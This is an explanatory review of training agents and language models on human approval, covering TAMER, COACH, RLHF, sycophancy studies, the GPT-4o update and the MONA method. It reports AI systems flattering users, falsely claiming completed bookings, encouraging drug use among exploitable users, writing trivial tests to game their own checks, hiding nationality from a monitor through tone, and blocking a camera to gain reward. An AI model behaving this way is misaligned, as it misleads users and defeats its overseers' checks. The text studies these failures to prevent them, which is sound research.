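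The mountain-car trainers had trained agents that ignored future approval, and might have pressed the keys differently for agents that considered it. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people train a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell maze, with γ fixed beforehand at one of five values. Success again fell as γ rose. When training ended, 35 of the 42 approval models contained a loop with a positive total. Most trainers whose robots had a γ of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward, which suggests that some had noticed the problem. One trainer, whose robot had a γ of 0.9, complained that only the punishment key worked.

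Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found a partial solution. When the robot reached the water, they sent it back to the start and let it treat the journey as continuing, so reaching the goal no longer ended its chance of future praise. With this change and 107 trainers, robots learned about as well with a γ of 0.99 as with lower values.

The far-sighted robots also seemed to have learned where the water was, not just a series of moves. Trainers had successfully taught 19 robots with γ at 0.99, and 18 of them reached the water from each of ten cells off the usual route. When the researchers blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another way, while no robot with a γ below 0.9 did. Some of this difference may be because the robots explored different parts of the maze during training.

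This solution may not work in larger environments. In a maze of 30 cells, the program could recalculate the value of every cell about 40 times per move. Knox and Stone also tried a method better suited to large tasks, which mostly updates places near the robot. With this method, the median robot needed 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, up from 70. They suspect that praise had raised the values of familiar cells while unvisited ones were still at 0, so the robot stayed where it was.

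### Praise as a message

Psychologists have often assumed that people learn from others' praise and punishment in the same way they learn from other rewards. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) question this assumption in *Social is special*. If people thought of teaching this way, they should avoid giving rewards that a learner could keep collecting by repeating the same loop of actions. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people avoid this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

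In one experiment, 39 people saw 24 single moves on a nine-tile grid, each made by a different virtual dog. The dogs were meant to walk up the left side and along the top to a house, and to stay out of a garden. After each move, the participant chose a response on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (1).

The responses of 36 participants would have made at least one loop worthwhile for the dog. To judge loops through the garden, the researchers used each participant's own opinion of whether a dog would find a given mix of scolding and praise worthwhile. On one loop, the dog walked most of the way to the house, cut down through the garden and returned to the start, which would have given it an average reward of 1.20 per lap.

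The participants mostly used one of two strategies. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could have collected rewards by walking back and forth.

A teacher might still remove the loop by giving fewer rewards as the dog improves. In a later experiment, 41 people trained a single scripted dog that performed perfectly for seven "days" in a row. The rewards for steps along the path shrank but did not disappear. By then the total reward for the garden loop was no longer clearly different from zero, though shorter loops could still have earned a positive total.

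Ho and colleagues then had people train programs that actually learned from their responses, in three experiments with 180 people each. Some programs were designed to maximise total reward, while others treated each response as evidence of the route the teacher intended. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably learned to go into the house. The first kind tended to stay outside and collect more praise.

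People did not give the reward maximisers less praise for steps along the path, even as these programs exploited that praise. The better a program was at maximising reward, the worse it tended to learn the task. But a simulated teacher that gave a large reward for reaching the house and punished wrong turns succeeded with every program, so the task was teachable.

These results suggest that people use praise to mean "that was right" and expect the learner to work out the rest. But the teacher's responses were the virtual dogs' only reward, whereas a real dog might get tired of walking in circles or want to go indoors. The teachers also had only ten short days to work out what was going wrong. Some of Knox and Stone's maze trainers seemed to adapt, so the habit may not be fixed. People appear to see punishment in a similar way. According to *Punishment*, they expect a punishment that only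 communicates disapproval to work as well as one that makes the recipient worse off.

### Better than usual

A trainer's feedback also depends on what the learner already does. A piano teacher may praise a beginner for getting through a tune with three mistakes, but frown if an advanced pupil does the same. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues showed this with another virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Each participant first saw the dog take either a bad route, a mediocre route or the best route twice. The dog then took the mediocre route, and participants gave feedback on its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

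The median response was 24 if the dog had been bad before, −23.5 if it had already been taking the mediocre route, and −18 if it had been taking the best route. People praised or scolded the same step depending on what the dog had done before. TAMER's model can't represent this difference because it predicts approval only from the situation and the action.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed an algorithm called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, which treats a response as an estimate of the action's advantage:

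advantage = value of this action − average value of what the agent does in this situation

Suppose the bad route is worth 2, the mediocre one 5 and the best one 8. A dog that always takes the bad route should get 5 − 2 = 3 for trying the mediocre one, while a dog that always takes the best route should get 5 − 8 = −3 for the same choice. Once a dog always takes the best route, taking it again earns 8 − 8 = 0, so the formula predicts that a trainer will stop praising a learned skill. The participants did not follow the formula exactly. They scolded a dog that kept to the mediocre route, perhaps out of impatience, when it should have got 0.

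COACH is an actor–critic program in which a person's feedback replaces the critic's. Praise makes the program more likely to repeat an action, scolding makes it less likely to, and silence has no effect.

Fading praise can mislead TAMER but not COACH. Suppose a trainer teaches a robot to stay still near a ball, gives full praise twice and weaker praise once, and then says nothing because the robot has learned. Suppose also that both learning rates are 0.5. This example uses a later version of TAMER, used in Knox and Stone's maze experiments, that counts silence as an approval of 0.

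| Trainer's response | TAMER's predicted approval for staying | COACH's preference for staying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| Silence | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| Silence | 0.16 | 1.25 |

If TAMER predicts an approval of 0.2 for moving forward, the robot now moves forward, although the trainer never objected to its staying. The 2009 version ignores silence, so the weaker praise would still have lowered its prediction for staying, but only to 0.63.

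MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of failure with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Using TAMER, they gave it many quick rewards for staying when it saw a ball, and taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was so far below the model's prediction that the estimate for staying fell below the estimate for moving.

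With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simplest. To teach one of the other two with COACH, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and rewarded it for arriving. The robot later went to the cylinder without the ball. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked, so the demonstration doesn't show how well COACH would work for an ordinary user.

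COACH can fail if people give a different kind of feedback, such as pressing the button only when the robot reaches its goal. Shah, Halpern and colleagues found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that COACH can learn poor behaviour under three feedback schemes. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges under all three.

Silence can also mean either that the agent did well, because the trainer only punishes mistakes, or that it did badly, because the trainer only rewards successes. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed algorithms that consider the trainer's teaching strategy when interpreting such feedback.

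### A button that needs no biscuit

Training these agents is much like training a dog. The trainer has to respond quickly, rewards small improvements and can use a lure. But the key the trainer presses doesn't have to be paired with food, as a clicker's sound does, because the designers of TAMER and COACH wrote its meaning into the program, as AIBO's designers did with "Bravo". Praise also doesn't lose its effect on the agent when it is repeated.

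These agents also don't acquire secondary reinforcers. Suppose a tone always sounds just before the trainer presses the good key. In a new-response test, a TAMER agent would not learn to repeat the action that produces the tone, because with γ at 0 no value passes back from the press to the tone. COACH has no critic to store a value for the tone. The far-sighted maze robots did have learned values, and came to favor places where they predicted praise.

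The trainer can still get tired. MacGlashan and colleagues mention an agent that learned how to behave in an online chat room by treating feedback from several users as reward. The agent had difficulty when the users gave less feedback.

### Adding approval to another reward

If a task already has a score, a designer can use approval alongside it. In Tetris, people taught the agents quickly, but the best programs eventually played far better, which suggests relying on people early and on the score later. Knox and Stone (2010) combined the two in this order in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. According to *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Knox and Stone proposed eight ways to do this and later studied agents that learn from both at once.

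The simplest way to combine the two numbers is to add them, as an earlier agent in a virtual kitchen did. This can bring back the loops if the agent looks far enough ahead, because generous praise may outweigh the score. Another method, called policy shaping, treats a press as evidence about which action is right and combines that evidence with what the agent has learned from the score. The praise then influences the agent's choices, but the agent does not try to accumulate it.

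The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction. It classes TAMER as a replacement for reward, but policy shaping and COACH as guidance that works alongside it. It also credits this line of research with recognising that human feedback is not a reward in the usual technical sense.

*Deep TAMER* (2017) extended TAMER to larger problems using neural networks that can learn from images, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) did the same for COACH.

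### Faces, brain signals and changing standards

Pressing keys is tiring, and people also react to robots in other ways. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used TAMER to study whether an agent could learn by treating its trainer's facial expressions as reward. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used signals decoded from people's brains to train a simulated robot arm to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere without hitting an obstacle. The arm learned much better with these signals than with only an occasional programmed reward, and about as well as with a detailed programmed reward.

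Such signals could spare the trainer a lot of work, but they are harder to interpret than a key press. A person presses a key to tell the robot something, while they may frown at something unrelated, such as a phone call. If people mean their praise as a message, an unintended reaction may carry less information about what the robot should do.

Deliberate feedback also changes over time. A trainer who was pleased with a score of 5 in the morning may expect 8 by the afternoon. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) deals with this by comparing the trainer's ratings only within a short period. If a person rates one moment 0.6 and another a few seconds later 0.3, the program records that the person preferred the first, without assuming that 0.6 will mean the same thing an hour later. The method builds on an earlier system, GUIDE, which trains a reward model on the person's ratings so that the agent can keep learning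 after the person stops giving feedback.

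## Language models trained on human approval

A chatbot in training writes far more answers than people can rate. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and use the model to score the other answers. The judgements are often comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Comparisons are less affected by changes in a person's standards during the day, because the person judges both answers at the same time.

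### From comparisons to scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled up a method that others had tried on small tasks. The agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots without seeing the score. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and from each pair chose the one closer to the goal. The agent kept practising while a program adjusted the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far.

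The reward model gives each clip or answer a score, and the scores predict people's choices:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. An answer can therefore have the highest score and still be bad, if the alternatives were worse. Christiano and colleagues compare this scoring to the Elo ratings of chess players, which predict who will win a game.

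A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. On robot tasks with a known reward function, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the true reward. Results on the Atari games were mixed. In one driving game, human feedback worked better than the standard method with the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, which had the same effect as reward shaping.

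However, people can only judge what they see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

### How training amplifies a small bias

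Developers who train a language model this way start with a model that can already write. They then adjust it to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average score − (1/β) × drift

The drift term measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. It is 0 if the model answers exactly as before, and it grows as the model more often gives answers that it would rarely have given at the start. This penalty is useful because the reward model was trained on a limited range of answers and may score unfamiliar ones inaccurately. The number β sets how hard the training pushes for a high score.

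*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the exact solution to this problem to study what happens when the raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) have a slight bias. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(β × score) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a model can give an accurate answer or a flattering one, and initially gives the flattering one 20% of the time. Raters prefer the flattering answer in 60% of comparisons, so its score is about 0.405 higher. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 1.5.

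| β | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

If raters choose flattery six times out of ten, training can therefore produce a model that flatters more than nine times out of ten.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models encourage it. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

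The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward model gave it higher scores, and less common on the others. So a reward model can also make a language model more truthful, if the people who trained it preferred corrections.

A rater may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because the rater believes the same false claim as the user. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Chatbot users do this when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

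### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations.

In the first, the brief *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

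OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines many reward signals when it trains a model, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

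An example with invented scores shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is

quality + w × approval

where w is the weight on approval. An accurate answer has a quality of 1.0 and an approval of 0.3, while a flattering answer has a quality of 0.6 and an approval of 0.9.

| Weight on approval | Accurate answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
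| 2/3 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 1.32 |

The flattering answer wins once the weight is above two thirds. If two separate changes each add 0.4 to the weight, a developer who tests them one at a time will see the accurate answer win both times, but the flattering answer will win when both changes are in place.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. The release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

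The trial with users was a poor check on this particular change because OpenAI's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If those ratings favour flattery, a model trained on them will become more flattering and do well in the trial as a result.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night, to reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

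OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems in a model as a reason to block its release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and user trials look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first explanation, it had said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy.

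This case does not show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of each change.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already tested what happens when user ratings are the whole reward. They started with a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that had been through safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After a few rounds of training, the model had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings:

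- Some users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and asked for support as if from a therapist. The model learned to encourage them.
- Other users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their knowledge. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users who were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked for advice. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
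- When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with them, even if their views were extreme.

Most real users would probably not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users who would. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character, much as a dog learns to beg only from the guest who feeds it. It encouraged them to take drugs and gave the other users sensible advice.

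Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly missed the change, probably because they did not include the kind of user that triggered it. Mixing in ordinary safety training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total.

The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task it led the model to stop lying about bookings and instead discourage users from travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

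Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in other models, including one more than three times as large. They tested only simulated users, and they acknowledge that some of these were unrealistic. In the smoking example, users who took the harmful advice always had a good experience and rated the model highly.

### What real users approve of

Later experiments with people suggest that approval does not keep rising as a model becomes more flattering. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, prompted GPT-5.4-mini in four ways. One prompt put accuracy first, one gave no special instructions, and two made the model sycophantic to different degrees.

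In one test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to factual questions. By the end, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed political topics with one of the versions. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respectfulness, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one, and had the lowest satisfaction ratings. But neither sycophantic version got clearly better ratings than the ordinary one.

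The participants may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone rather than its willingness to disagree, because the instructions changed both. They were also discussing opinions, so their ratings do not show that they would prefer a factual error.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) also found little demand for extra flattery. They had 1,500 people make decisions, such as how to invest or share money, sometimes after talking to a chatbot. People found a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic very slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. If users always rewarded more flattery, they would have preferred the sycophantic chatbot.

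The two studies suggest that users penalise a model for agreeing less than they are used to, but do not reward it for agreeing more. If so, training on their approval would discourage corrections but would not make models increasingly flattering. This is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4o update, which users seemed to like in OpenAI's trial. Perhaps the update was subtler than the instructions in these experiments, or its other improvements pleased people. If models can learn to single out a small group of users, as in the therapy experiment, the average user's preferences offer limited protection.

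Sycophantic advice can still be useful. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, an ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for what a person was already inclined to do than against it. But people who leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to it, apparently because it gave them enough new information to outweigh its bias. This convergence almost disappeared with a more sycophantic chatbot.

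### How easily models of 2026 give in

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their participants' standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it. They found no clear trend in this imbalance since 2024.

Tests with longer conversations show a bigger problem. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn user who was mistaken about a fact or believed a stereotype. The simulated user made a new argument after each reply, and the conversation ended when the tested model endorsed the false belief or had replied 25 times.

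| Model | Gave in on a fact within 5 replies | Within 25 | Gave in on a stereotype within 5 replies | Within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for facts include between 2 and 8 questions out of 100 that the model did not answer correctly even in its first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, which may have affected its own result.

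In many cases the models gave in even though their written reasoning contained the right answer. One simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but agreed with the user in its twelfth reply, after describing agreement as a lie in its reasoning. Tang and colleagues found the correct answer in DeepSeek's reasoning for 83% of the factual questions on which it gave in. For Claude Sonnet 5, they found it in half of the cases they could check. Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the model's position 44% of the time, compared with 20% for appeals to logic.

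Some of this behaviour starts before training with human approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from before any chatbot training to the finished product. When a question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even the versions without chatbot training shifted towards B. They shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. A model can learn this from ordinary text, where experts are more often right.

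The results were different when the researchers replied to each model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Versions without chatbot training mostly kept their answers, while every version with it gave up correct answers more often.

Approval was not the only cause. Chatbots are usually trained first to imitate examples of good answers, and later on comparisons between answers. In one family of models, the tendency to give in was strongest after the imitation stage, and training on comparisons reduced it. In another family, it increased at every stage. The study covered only multiple-choice questions and mainly models much smaller than commercial ones, so the stages may contribute differently in ChatGPT or Claude.

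### A score that does not fade

A reward model gets its scores from human judgements, much as a tone gets its value from being paired with food. The tone loses that value through extinction when food no longer follows it, but nothing similar happens to a fixed reward model. If the model scores flattery too highly, it will keep doing so, even if users are making worse decisions or are tired of being flattered.

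When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, some agents playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The early comparisons had captured only part of good play, and the reward model kept rewarding that part after the agents had mastered it.

Devaluation is a closer comparison than extinction in one respect. Parkinson's rats kept working for a cue after the sugar water it signalled had begun to make them sick, just as a language model is still optimized for a score after the flattery that raises it has stopped being helpful. But the rats could still discover their mistake by hearing the cue and tasting the sugar water again, while a language model in training gets only the score.

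The penalty for drift limits how far the model can move towards flattery, but it does not solve this problem, because it applies equally to changes that make the model more honest.

### New judgements and checked answers

The most direct remedy is to keep collecting judgements, as Christiano and colleagues did in their main experiments. People who see the agent's latest behaviour can mark down an endless rally, and the reward model learns to score it lower. This restores something like extinction, because behaviour that people no longer approve of stops earning reward.

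New judgements help only with faults that people notice and dislike. More comparisons from the same camera would have kept rewarding the robot hand for appearing to grasp the object, so the researchers had to change what people could see. Similarly, if ChatGPT's users liked being flattered, more of their ratings would only have kept rewarding flattery. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that reward models can learn biases in raters' preferences, which training can then amplify.

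OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction addresses part of this, because people may judge advice differently once they have lived with the results. But someone who is happier with ChatGPT after a month may have read hundreds of its answers. Working out which answers made them happier is like the chess program's problem of working out which moves led to a win, but with much noisier results.

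Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.405 would cancel the flattering answer's lead, so its share would stay at 20% no matter how strongly training favored high scores. This requires a program that reliably detects agreement, including agreement by hint or omission, and the language model may learn to agree in ways the program misses. The penalty is also designed only to stop sycophancy from increasing, so it would leave in place any that the model had already learned, such as the deference to claims that Yao and colleagues found.

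For some tasks, developers can replace human approval with an automatic check. A program can run code against tests, check a mathematical proof line by line, or compare an answer with a known result. Such a check is an explicit reward function, like the chess program's 1 for a win. The reward does not depend on a rater's mood or beliefs, and flattery does not increase it.

Explicit rewards also carry their usual risks. If the tests for a sorting program use only three lists, a program that just stores the sorted versions of those lists will pass. Shapira and colleagues point out that a biased explicit reward results from a badly specified check, whereas a reward model can reproduce its raters' preferences perfectly and still give flattery higher scores.

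Training a model by checking its answers also does not by itself teach it to defend them. If no one objects during training, a model could solve every training problem and still back down when a user objects. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better than factual errors because safety training penalises them for endorsing stereotypes, while no similar training teaches them to stand by facts.

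Developers could add such training by having a simulated user dispute the model's answer and rewarding the model only if its final answer is correct. They would need to include cases in which the user is right, or the model would learn to keep its first answer regardless. Yao and colleagues found that chatbot training already makes models less likely to change their initial answers, whether right or wrong. Ideally, a model would change its answer in response to a good argument but not a bare objection.

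Developers can also give correctness more weight in the overall reward. In the invented example, if the weight on quality doubled, approval would need twice as much weight before flattery earned more reward. But none of this helps much when someone asks whether to leave a job or how to comfort a grieving friend. No program can check those answers, so the quality score also has to come from someone's judgement.

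## Two proposals to make approval the agent's aim

An agent trained on someone's judgement can exploit whatever that person overlooks. Two proposals try to make approval a safer goal. In one, an overseer rates each step by how good an idea it seems, never by its results. In the other, programmers would give a future AI a built-in drive for approval, modelled on the one Steven Byrnes thinks people have.

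### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, later first author on the 2017 paper about learning from comparisons, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates before each action how highly a person called Hugh would rate each option if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the option with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead look for the action that leads to the best outcome.

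In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if better ones exist. Christiano accepted this because he expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does half-hearted work, and Hugh can notice and fix the problem. An agent with a badly specified goal may work against its users and have a reason to hide that from them.

Hugh's ratings still have to reflect how much worse one action is than another. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead rate the detour 0.995 when the bridge is sound, because it adds only a few minutes, the detour's expected rating is just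 over 0.995 and Arthur takes it.

Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both him and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits what Arthur can do. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a version of the essay on an explanatory website, lists ways around this limit. Arthur may make billions of small decisions a second, each of which Hugh could hypothetically think about in depth. Hugh's imagined ratings could also draw on powerful computers, many assistants or hindsight, and Arthur could help Hugh oversee a more capable successor. A later essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, defines the best action as the one the operator would consider good "upon reflection".

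### A short-sighted agent and a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method, *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. They were most concerned about hacks that need at least two steps, none of which earns a high reward alone. Someone who inspects the steps separately may see nothing wrong with any of them.

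Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its total discounted future reward. MONA trains it to maximise only

reward now + approval now

Approval here is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent's training ignores everything after the current step, while the overseer looks as far ahead as they can. TAMER agents had the same short horizon, but MONA uses it to keep the agent from learning long plans that the overseer does not understand.

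Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and gets marks for passing its own tests. The overseer checks that the tests are correct but overlooks whether they are demanding. With invented marks and no discounting, the choice looks like this:

| Tests | Marks for the tests | Marks for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

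Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they lead to a higher total reward. MONA compares only the marks for the tests themselves, which are equal, so the agent has no reason to make them trivial. The overseer does not have to recognise the trick, as long as the approval does not favour it. If trivial tests were easier to get right and so earned a mark of 0.95, MONA would favour them too.

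In ordinary training, trivial tests gain value much as a tone does when food follows it. MONA prevents this secondary reinforcement between steps because no value passes back to the tests from the marks for the program.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Unlike an ordinary agent, which has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, a MONA agent has no incentive to control any of them when it chooses an action. It can still gain by influencing the approval it is about to get, for example by making a bad action sound sensible. The proof covers only the incentives that training creates, so a model might still pursue a long-term scheme for some other reason, such as a character it acquired earlier.

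### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods got the same feedback at each step, and only the horizon differed.

One was a real version of the programming example. Gemini wrote ten tests for a simple Python problem, and another language model marked them for validity and correctness. Gemini then wrote a program and earned marks for passing the tests. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement through training.

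With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on demanding tests that the researchers had held back. Training with MONA produced lower measured reward but better programs. Models trained with either method tried writing very simple tests, but only ordinary training reinforced this behavior.

In the loan task, the model first rewrote an invented loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers biased the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while comparing the applicant's income with their expenses gave the right answer only 70% of the time.

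Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. One applicant was a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that she had very little money to spare. This model's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without nationality, and became much less accurate when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

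The monitor had less influence than one might expect. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, but the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that Gemini tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The remaining environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The camera was supposed to end the task when it detected the first box going in. An agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push in both, which earned more reward unless it took about 100 extra steps. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to do this, but MONA agents did not.

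This success depended on accurate approval. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved as they wanted, then added random errors to imitate a less reliable overseer. As the errors grew, the agent had to look several steps ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to block the camera. But a designer who does not know what the hack looks like would find it hard to choose such a horizon.

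### How results leak into approval

An overseer might reasonably want to see where an action leads before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision after each summary, and used the accuracy of that decision as the approval for the summary. The summaries again carried hidden information about nationality, because the model learned which tone would sway the copy. The model could no longer coordinate with its own later behaviour, but it could still learn to influence another decision-maker.

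They describe six ways to set the approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer sets the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Judge whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | The agent can use only plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent misses good plans the overseer does not understand |
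| Ask a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a successful hack and reward it |
| Have the overseer finish the task, then score the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Let the agent finish the task in a simulator | The incentives are much like those of ordinary training |
| Let the agent finish the task in the real world | The method becomes ordinary training |

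In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was expected to score well. Greater expertise can therefore bring back the problem if the expert predicts the score instead of judging whether the method is acceptable. Christiano's suggestion that Hugh use hindsight carries a similar risk when the results can be manipulated.

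### What short-sightedness costs

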